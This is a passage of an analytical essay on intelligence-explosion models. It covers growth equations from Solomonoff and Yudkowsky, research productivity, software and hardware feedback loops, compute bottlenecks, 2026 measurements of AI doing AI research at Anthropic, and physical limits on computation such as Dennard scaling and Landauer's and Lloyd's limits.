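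We can estimate β from the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Progress stayed at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, so c must have grown in proportion to x^β. An eighteenfold increase is 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21 to 25 times over the period, depending on when it began and ended. Dividing 4.2 by these numbers gives a β of 0.17 to 0.20, or about 0.2. Each doubling of chip density therefore took about 15 per cent more research than the last.

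To see whether the infinity point survives, combine the new equation with Solomonoff's first, dc/dt = Rx. Since dx/dt = A·c·x^(1−β), dividing one by the other gives:

dc/dx = R·x^β/(A·c)

Multiplying both sides by c and integrating gives (c² − 1)/2 = R(x^(1+β) − 1)/(A(1 + β)). When x is large, c is therefore nearly proportional to x^((1+β)/2). Substituting this into the equation for dx/dt makes the growth rate of x proportional to:

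x^((3−β)/2)

As in Moravec's equations, x reaches infinity at a finite date if the power is greater than 1. The power here is (3 − β)/2, so this happens whenever β is less than 1. With β at 0.2 and Solomonoff's budget of ten million dollars a year, x reaches infinity after 14.6 years instead of 11.0. His Milestone G, a community a hundred times the original size, comes after about 14 years.

Yudkowsky's series has the same limit on β. Each doubling takes 2^β times as much thinking as the last, but the researchers think twice as fast, so each round lasts 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. If β is less than 1, the rounds get shorter and add up to 2/(1 − 2^(β−1)) years.

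| β | Extra work for each doubling | Total time to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 4.0 years |
| 0.2 | 15% | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 6.8 years |
| 0.9 | 87% | 30 years |
| 1 | 100% | never; every round takes 2 years |

The eighteenfold fall in productivity adds only about eight months to the speed argument's four years. The fall took more than forty years, during which chip density rose several millionfold. If a team of constant size had kept working at human speed with β at 0.2, computing power would have grown roughly as the fifth power of time. That is slower than exponential growth, but in Yudkowsky's 2008 model even growth as the square of time would be enough for an infinity point.

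This estimate of β could still be a poor guide to the future. It averages over a period when engineers could keep making the same basic components smaller, and doublings could become much harder as that approach runs out. It also measures chip density, and increases in density have not brought much higher clock speeds since the mid-2000s.

Delays and harder ideas could also make each other worse. Suppose that f is 0.1 and β is 0.2. If only the thinking gets harder, the researchers become a million times as fast after 8.2 years, instead of 7.6. But harder problems may also require more experiments. If each round required 15 per cent more of them than the one before, and the researchers had to run them one after another, the waiting would grow by 15 per cent a round too. By the eighteenth round, it would exceed two years, so hardware would be improving more slowly than it did under human engineers.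 The millionfold increase would take about 24 years. Running experiments side by side would avoid much of this delay, provided that the researchers had the equipment and could plan each experiment without waiting for the result of another.

### Many researchers or fast ones

Suppose a research project has a thousand steps, each of which takes one person a day and depends on the result of the step before. A thousand people would need a thousand days to finish it, just as one person would, because only one of them could work at a time. Someone who thinks a thousand times as fast would finish in a day. If the steps were independent, the thousand people would also finish in a day, but they would still be no faster than the fast thinker, who could do each person's work in turn.

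Researchers in a large group may also make the same discovery without knowing about each other's work, and they have to spend time explaining their ideas to each other. Yudkowsky added that every human scientist needs years of education, most of which repeats what other scientists have already learned. AI systems could avoid repeating this education by copying one trained system. But the copies might all think of the same ideas, so a thousand of them could be less useful than a thousand different people.

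Yudkowsky thought that human science benefits much more from extra time than from extra scientists. As evidence, he suggested that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had vastly more scientists. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a distance. He also inferred that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones, because it had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips in half the time. But there are simpler explanations. Intel already spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research and may have seen no profit in doubling that. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

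Yudkowsky considered several explanations for the poor return on extra scientists. Problems might be getting harder about as fast as fields hire people. Discoveries might have to come in sequence, so that most of the added scientists have little important work to do. Or human institutions might be at fault, in which case the problem might not apply to AI. He favoured the last explanation. The researcher counts in the study by Bloom and colleagues do not show which explanation is right, because an industry would need more researchers over time either if ideas were getting harder to find or if each extra researcher contributed less.

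Economists often model the loss from working in parallel by assuming that n researchers achieve n^λ times as much as one. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If λ is 0.7, a thousand researchers achieve as much as one researcher working about 126 times as fast. That speed falls to about 32 times if λ is 0.5, and 8 times if λ is 0.3.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses such exponents to estimate how much automated researchers might speed up AI research. It compares three imaginary companies that try to improve AI algorithms. Each has the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) running for a year.

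| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Average for a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies, after rapid hiring | All world-class |

NormalCorp represents a future AI company with human staff, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over the research. AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each calendar year gives them the equivalent of 50 years to work.

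Greenblatt and Lifland use SlowCorp to test intuitions. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of progress in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. They argue that if having fewer, slower researchers would be such a handicap, having more, faster ones should be a comparable advantage. AutomatedCorp should then make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times.

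They tried to allow for the declining value of extra staff by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's researchers and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. If λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, each increase roughly triples what the staff can do.

One objection is that slowing researchers down may reduce progress far more than speeding them up would increase it. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland answer with an imaginary species that thinks 50 times more slowly than people. These aliens could raise the same objection to speeding up to our normal pace. Greenblatt and Lifland think we should expect similar gains from speeding up to the human level and from speeding up beyond it, unless there is some reason to believe the benefits stop at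 exactly that level.

The alien example is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human speed is special, but it is less useful for estimating the size of the gain, because the comparison relies on guesses about SlowCorp. Human researchers lose time starting a project and switching between tasks, so they may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. A company that had always worked at that pace would presumably also have developed methods to suit it.

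Even their estimate falls well short of proportional growth. AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast, are 50 times as numerous and are better on average, but research goes only about 20 times as fast. If the entire gain came from speed and hardware research followed the same pattern, each doubling of speed would make research about 1.7 times as fast. With β at 0.2, each round would be about a third shorter than the last, and Yudkowsky's series would take a little over six years. There would still be an infinity point, but only if the same pattern continued at much higher speeds, where delays would matter more.

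The figures for AutomatedCorp are forecasts, not measurements of existing AI agents. They closely match the estimates in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, and Greenblatt's own estimates were similar. The fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three for working day and night, plus an allowance for coordinating well and passing simpler tasks to smaller models. The AI's underlying thinking speed would therefore be less than 17 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first automated researchers might be slower and fewer, because they might need a lot of computing power to reason well.

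Their estimates also show how a company might choose between more researchers and faster ones. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its researchers, which is enough for 200,000 at 50 times human speed or ten million at human speed. If output is proportional to speed, the smaller, faster group achieves about 15 times as much when λ is 0.3, and about three times as much when it is 0.7. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because chips run AI systems more efficiently at lower speeds, so the company could run more than ten million slow researchers.

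Losses from parallel work affect Solomonoff's model much more than Yudkowsky's. The next table extends the earlier calculations to λ = 0.5, both for Solomonoff's budget of ten million dollars a year and for a fixed team whose members get faster.

| Assumption | Solomonoff's infinity point | End of Yudkowsky's series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 11.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Ideas get harder | 14.6 years | 4.7 years |
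| Parallel work is less productive | 17.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Both | 23.1 years | 4.3 years |

If ideas get harder to find, Yudkowsky's series ends sooner when parallel work is also inefficient. In that case, the eighteenfold increase in chip researchers produced only about 4.2 times as much useful research, so the work must have become harder more slowly than the number of researchers suggests, with an exponent of about 0.1 instead of 0.2. A team of fixed size that thinks faster faces only this smaller increase in difficulty and loses nothing to overcrowding.

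## Whether better programs suffice without better chips

A new chip must be manufactured before anyone can use it, however fast its designers think. Programs can be improved without that delay, although a new AI model takes a few months to train. If better programs alone were enough for an explosion, self-improving AI would avoid most of the delays that stretch out Yudkowsky's series of doublings.

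Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that existing computers would be enough. He expected that a program that made itself more efficient would free up computing power, which it could use to improve itself further. He thought he could build a transhuman intelligence even with much less computing power than a human brain has, using a substantial part of the Internet of the time, although this would probably take ten years instead of five. He concluded that humanity already had the resources for a singularity, even if every field except his own stopped making technical progress.

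Hutter reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. He asked what would happen if the inhabitants of his simulated world had only a fixed amount of computing power. They would still produce inventions, fashions and art, and their society might go through sudden upheavals or collapses, but they could not build faster computers. He found an intelligence explosion in such a world implausible, even if the inhabitants improved their own algorithms, but he offered no calculation to support this.

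The two claims conflict less than they seem to. In Hutter's scenario, the hardware never improves. Yudkowsky claimed that it didn't have to improve before the process started. Once a transhuman intelligence existed, he was counting on nanotechnology to provide "fast infrastructures" for the rest of the process. A limited burst of software progress would therefore be enough for his forecast, as long as it produced a machine that could design much better hardware.

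### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the ways in which AI could improve AI into three loops.

- In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and the methods for getting good results from a trained model.
- In the chip technology loop, they take over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories can make better chips.
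- In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, and also mine and transport the materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, but less to improve an existing one | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt the factories, and many more to print the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

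The percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Once AI systems are doing all the work, a loop accelerates if each step in AI progress takes less time than the one before.

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

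Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is also done largely on computers, but its specialists work for other companies and often teach their skills to apprentices in person. Chip production would probably come last because it requires advanced robots. The earlier loops would keep running when later ones started. They estimate a 75 per cent chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90 per cent chance for all three together.

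The software loop is the fastest, but it gains the least from each doubling of research. Each past doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, which agrees with the last section's exponent β of about 0.2 for chips, since 1/0.2 is 5. The hardware figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled and not the laboratories. The corresponding estimate for software is only about 1.2.

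Software progress could be very fast for a while and then slow down until better chips sped it up again. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, the software explosion fades after a gain equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computing power. The later explosions, which depend on chips and factories, start slowly and eventually become extremely fast.

### More copies or better minds

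The chip technology loop closely resembles Solomonoff's argument, because cheaper computing makes it possible to run more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. The software loop looks more like Good's argument, because each AI system designs a better one.

But the software loop does not always make AI systems more intelligent. Suppose an AI system rewrites its program to give the same answers with half the computation. The owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips, or perhaps run each copy faster, but no copy can solve a problem that the old program could never solve. This is a population explosion or a speed explosion without new chips. The chip technology loop can also do more than add researchers, because developers can train more capable models on better chips.

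*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of software progress separately. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli objects to models that add all researchers into a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

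In his model, an explosion needs both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI systems can do research, but they have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't, just as chip engineers with faster design tools still had to do the rest of their work. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to run all of them, so the amount of AI labour does not grow.

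Tadepalli's distinction does not quite match the one between the two arguments. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, he counts the improvement as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task very well is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. Good would presumably have called the improved model more intelligent.

### When the software loop accelerates

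Let x be the efficiency of the programs, so that doubling x halves the computing needed for each artificial researcher. If the stock of chips stays the same, the number of researchers rises in proportion to x. The equation for research that gets harder then becomes:

(dx/dt)/x = k·x^λ·x^(−β) = k·x^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant, λ allows for the losses from parallel work, and β now measures how quickly software research gets harder. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

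Suppose r is 1.2. Doubling research effort makes programs 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many researchers. That is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only about 1.7 times as many researchers, and progress slows down.

Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r with several published ones. The last column below is a worked illustration that does not come from his paper. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, close to the recent pace, and that nothing is lost through parallel work (λ = 1).

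| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10 years |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision, used by Davidson and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 years |
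| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 years |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold gain would take about 15 months if r were 3.6, the highest value in the table, and about 9,000 years if r were 0.4, the lowest.

The ranges are wide partly because researchers disagree about how fast programs have been improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. One study found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Another found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Estimates for the whole process of building a model include factors of 3.5 and 10. Efficiency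 doubles about every 20 months at the slowest of these rates and in less than four months at the fastest.

Even these estimates mostly concern the computing needed to train a model, while the number of artificial researchers depends on the computing needed to run one, so Tadepalli gives most weight to evidence about running models. The computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He combines this with three estimates based on training and gets a factor of 2.5. The staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the yearly doublings in efficiency by the yearly doublings in staff gives his r of 1.07.

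He measures capability with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. On these figures, capability grows about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, although the uncertainty range again runs from well below the threshold to far above it.

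These time horizons are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR could measure without new tasks. It is therefore uncertain whether capability will keep growing as Tadepalli assumes.

He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for identifying the tighter constraint, which was efficiency in 80 per cent of them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

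### Experiments need chips too

An AI researcher who thinks of a better way to train models still has to test it, and that takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If AI systems became excellent researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same, they would have to share the same computers for their experiments. Tadepalli leaves this problem out of his model.

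How serious the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Let L be the amount of thinking and E the amount of computing for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two are initially equally important, a standard formula for research output is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens to R when L increases and E stays at 1.

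| σ | Output with 10 times as much thinking | Output with 1,000 times as much thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, research output has an upper limit, however many researchers there are. If σ is 0.5, for example, output can at most double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses two models to estimate how easily thinking can substitute for computing (σ) at leading AI companies. In the first, thinking is a strong substitute, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The second accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on the largest AI models, and its estimate of σ is about zero. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and they hope randomized experiments will provide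 better evidence.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a program that halves the computing needed to train a model lets them run twice as many tests on the same chips. But they will have to wait for chips to become free if they can learn what they need only from experiments that use a large part of the company's computing.

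There is some evidence that small experiments can mislead, since algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which a model's capability, C, depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and the computing used to train it, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 has no effect. Better algorithms would help only after the company had bought more chips. However, researchers may have favoured algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might find algorithms that made better use of the chips they had.

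Another reply is to compare companies with equal computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp no more chips than its human-staffed rival, and still guessed that it would make progress about twenty times as fast. But this is a guess about how well AI researchers would choose and design their experiments, so it does not settle the value of σ.

A software explosion could also stop early because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that one's computing to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore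 expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

They also describe a way out of the shortage of computing, in which more capable AI earns more money and its developer spends it on chips. This could keep progress accelerating, but it would no longer be an explosion from software alone.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or worked closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work,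 but did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

Claude also helped produce these figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded its automation level. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the ratings task by task.

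The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the tasks it leads.

METR studied speed more directly, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to a November summary by the news agency AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, although much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted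 in several ways.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also reported METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace might well increase further.

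The table compares these results with others that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves.

| Measurement | Result | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using Claude's ratings |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
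| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by AI for internal coding | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
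| Pace of AI development at Anthropic | About twice as fast as a year earlier | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The figures for code and productivity are much larger than METR's figure for overall progress. They cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but we should expect a gap if writing code is only one part of the research. Even a doubled pace would not prove that the loop can sustain itself, because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips quickly. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without those additions.

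Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to test this condition in September. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of a model's algorithms adds about 4.5 points to its score. They estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which they express as about 15 per cent more research for each point.

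Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although they think that figure is very likely too high. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the evidence showed no clear benefit from using AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms increases research effort by only about half. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

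The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1. The loop would then need only about 7 per cent more research per point, and the reported gain would be enough. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, the loop would need about 18 per cent, twice the reported gain.

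## What physics and mathematics allow

Every model in the earlier sections lets some quantity keep doubling, but no quantity in a physical machine can double forever. Within ten years of Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians, for example, processor clock speeds had almost stopped rising because faster chips would have run too hot.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In theory, chip makers could avoid this problem by lowering the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. The heat from each square millimetre of a chip is proportional to:

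number of gates × capacitance of each gate × clock rate × voltage²

A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step, and its capacitance determines how much charge is needed to switch it. If all lengths and voltages shrink by a factor of 1.4, twice as many gates fit into the same area, each with 0.7 times the capacitance. The gates can switch 1.4 times as fast, and the square of the voltage halves. The heat the chip produces is proportional to the product of these four quantities, which changes by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.5, or about 1. The chip therefore has twice as many gates and a faster clock but produces no more heat.

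In practice, chips got hotter. The National Research Council notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts during the late 1980s and early 1990s while transistors kept shrinking, and that the heat per square millimetre kept rising even after voltages began to fall. Lower voltages slowed the increase, but The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that it was difficult to go below one volt, and that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked a lot of current once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each generation of chips produces twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. The heat still rises by 40 per cent if the clock rate is also held constant.

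Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). The industry had forecast 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 in practice. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's dated the slowdown in clock speeds to about the beginning of 2003. Consumer processors still ran at about 3 to 4 gigahertz when *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) appeared.

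Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage, which saves a lot of power. Two cores at half the clock rate and 70 per cent of the voltage can do as much work as one fast core with about half the power, if the work divides evenly between them. But each chain of steps takes twice as long. Sutter and Larus (2005) warned that the new chips would benefit only programs that could do several things at once, and that other programs might even run slightly slower.

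### What the stall does to the hardware argument

Yudkowsky's series depends on each new chip making the same researchers think faster. If the new chip instead lets twice as many researchers work at the old speed, the length of the next round depends on how well research divides among them. Doubling the number of researchers makes research 2^λ times as fast, where the exponent λ accounts for losses from parallel work. The series then lasts 4 years if λ is 1, 6.8 years if it is 0.5, and 10.7 years if it is 0.3. If every step of the research has to wait for the one before, λ is zero and every round still takes two years.

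Even with a limit on clock speed, a program that worked like a brain could in principle run much faster than a brain if it ran on enough processors. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a 3-gigahertz processor completes 30 million clock cycles in the time between two firings.

The practical difficulty is moving data between the parts. Leitl raised a similar objection in 1996, that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected massively parallel machines to bring one more jump in performance before manufacturers reached the limits of printing chips with light and had to wait for nanotechnology. His objection still applies to language models, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip can use the same parameters for many copies of the model at once, so it is often cheaper to run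 more copies than to speed one up.

The stall weakens Solomonoff's argument less, because his equations use the price of computing rather than the speed of any one machine. But heat also affects that price, because a chip with more transistors than it can safely power must keep some of them switched off. Markov cited extrapolations in which 99 per cent of a chip would soon be switched off at any given time. Solomonoff's buyers would then be paying for transistors they could not use. They would also have to pay for electricity, which his equations leave out.

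Chip makers have also overcome limits that once looked firm. Markov's example is the rule that a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. By this rule, 193-nanometre lasers with the best modern optics should not be able to print features smaller than about 70 nanometres. Engineers nevertheless used them to make the generation of chips known as 14-nanometre, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Limits that follow from the basic laws of physics are harder to avoid.

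### Heat, energy and the speed of light

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. The information about its earlier value cannot vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of molecules. Erasing one bit produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

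Current chips are far from Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that they perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, the limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹, three million times as many. Only about a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the current kind of chip.

Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible operations, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers can do any computation using only such operations. But *Engines of Parsimony* points out that even these operations produce some heat in practice, and a computer also has to erase its errors.

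Energy also limits speed. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a physical system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a completely distinguishable state, where E is in joules and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. They calculated that an extra joule can never add more than about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

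Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this result to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that could use all of its mass as energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². Dividing 4E by h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is only one doubling above the limit that Margolus and Levitin's rate would give. Lloyd used a higher rate because a system can flip between two states twice as fast as it can go through a long series of different ones.

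Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit, Lloyd estimated a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

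The larger figure also assumes that energy alone limits computing speed, an assumption Jordan (2017) rejected in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*. His theoretical quantum computer can carry out a calculation of any length in roughly the minimum time for flipping one bit. Its successive states overlap so much that it passes through only about three completely distinguishable ones, however many steps the calculation has. But longer calculations need more components in the computer's internal clock, so Jordan concluded that a limit would follow from further assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send signals. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives a maximum number of operations from energy and time.

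Neither bound determines how fast a single chain of thought can run. Margolus and Levitin showed that dividing energy among many parts leaves the total number of operations unchanged, so a machine at the limit could be one very fast processor or many slow ones. Lloyd's laptop would mostly have to work in parallel, because each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine. Compressing the laptop would shorten this delay, but its computation would become fully serial only if it were compressed into a black hole.

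Signal delays matter more as a mind gets larger or faster. The table shows how long a one-way message at the speed of light would seem to take.

| Distance | Actual time | For a mind at 1,000 times human speed | For a mind at a million times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 centimetres | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 100 metres | 0.3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
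| London to New York | 19 milliseconds | 19 seconds | 5 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |

At human speed, a mind could fill a large building without noticing any delay between its parts. At a million times human speed, the delay between two halves of the same building would seem about as long as on a poor telephone line, and a mind divided between London and New York would work more like two colleagues who write to each other. These delays weaken Solomonoff's case for one large machine, which relied on the machine's parts sharing everything in detail.

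Packing the parts closely together helps, but it makes cooling harder. A computer ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume, so it can hold a thousand times as many processors, but it has only a hundred times the surface through which heat can escape.

### How much difference a ceiling makes

In Yudkowsky's series, an upper limit on speed prevents it from becoming infinite. The effect on the date depends on how far the limit is above the starting speed. The researchers are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start when 4/2ⁿ years remain. If F is the ratio of the maximum speed to the starting speed, they therefore reach the maximum after 4 − 4/F years.

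The table applies this to several possible limits. It starts from 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low end of the estimates Hutter cites for the human brain's capacity, and assumes that all the extra computing goes into making the same researchers faster.

| Ceiling | Increase in speed (F) | Doublings | When the researchers reach it | Calendar time for a century of thinking at that speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
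| Two doublings | 4 | 2 | 3 years | 25 years |
| Four doublings | 16 | 4 | 3 years 9 months | 6 years |
| Current chip technology | 200 | 7.6 | 1 week before the 4-year point | 6 months |
| Landauer's limit | 3 million | 21.5 | 42 seconds before | 18 minutes |
| Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter | 10²⁵ | 83 | Far less than a second before | Far less than a second |
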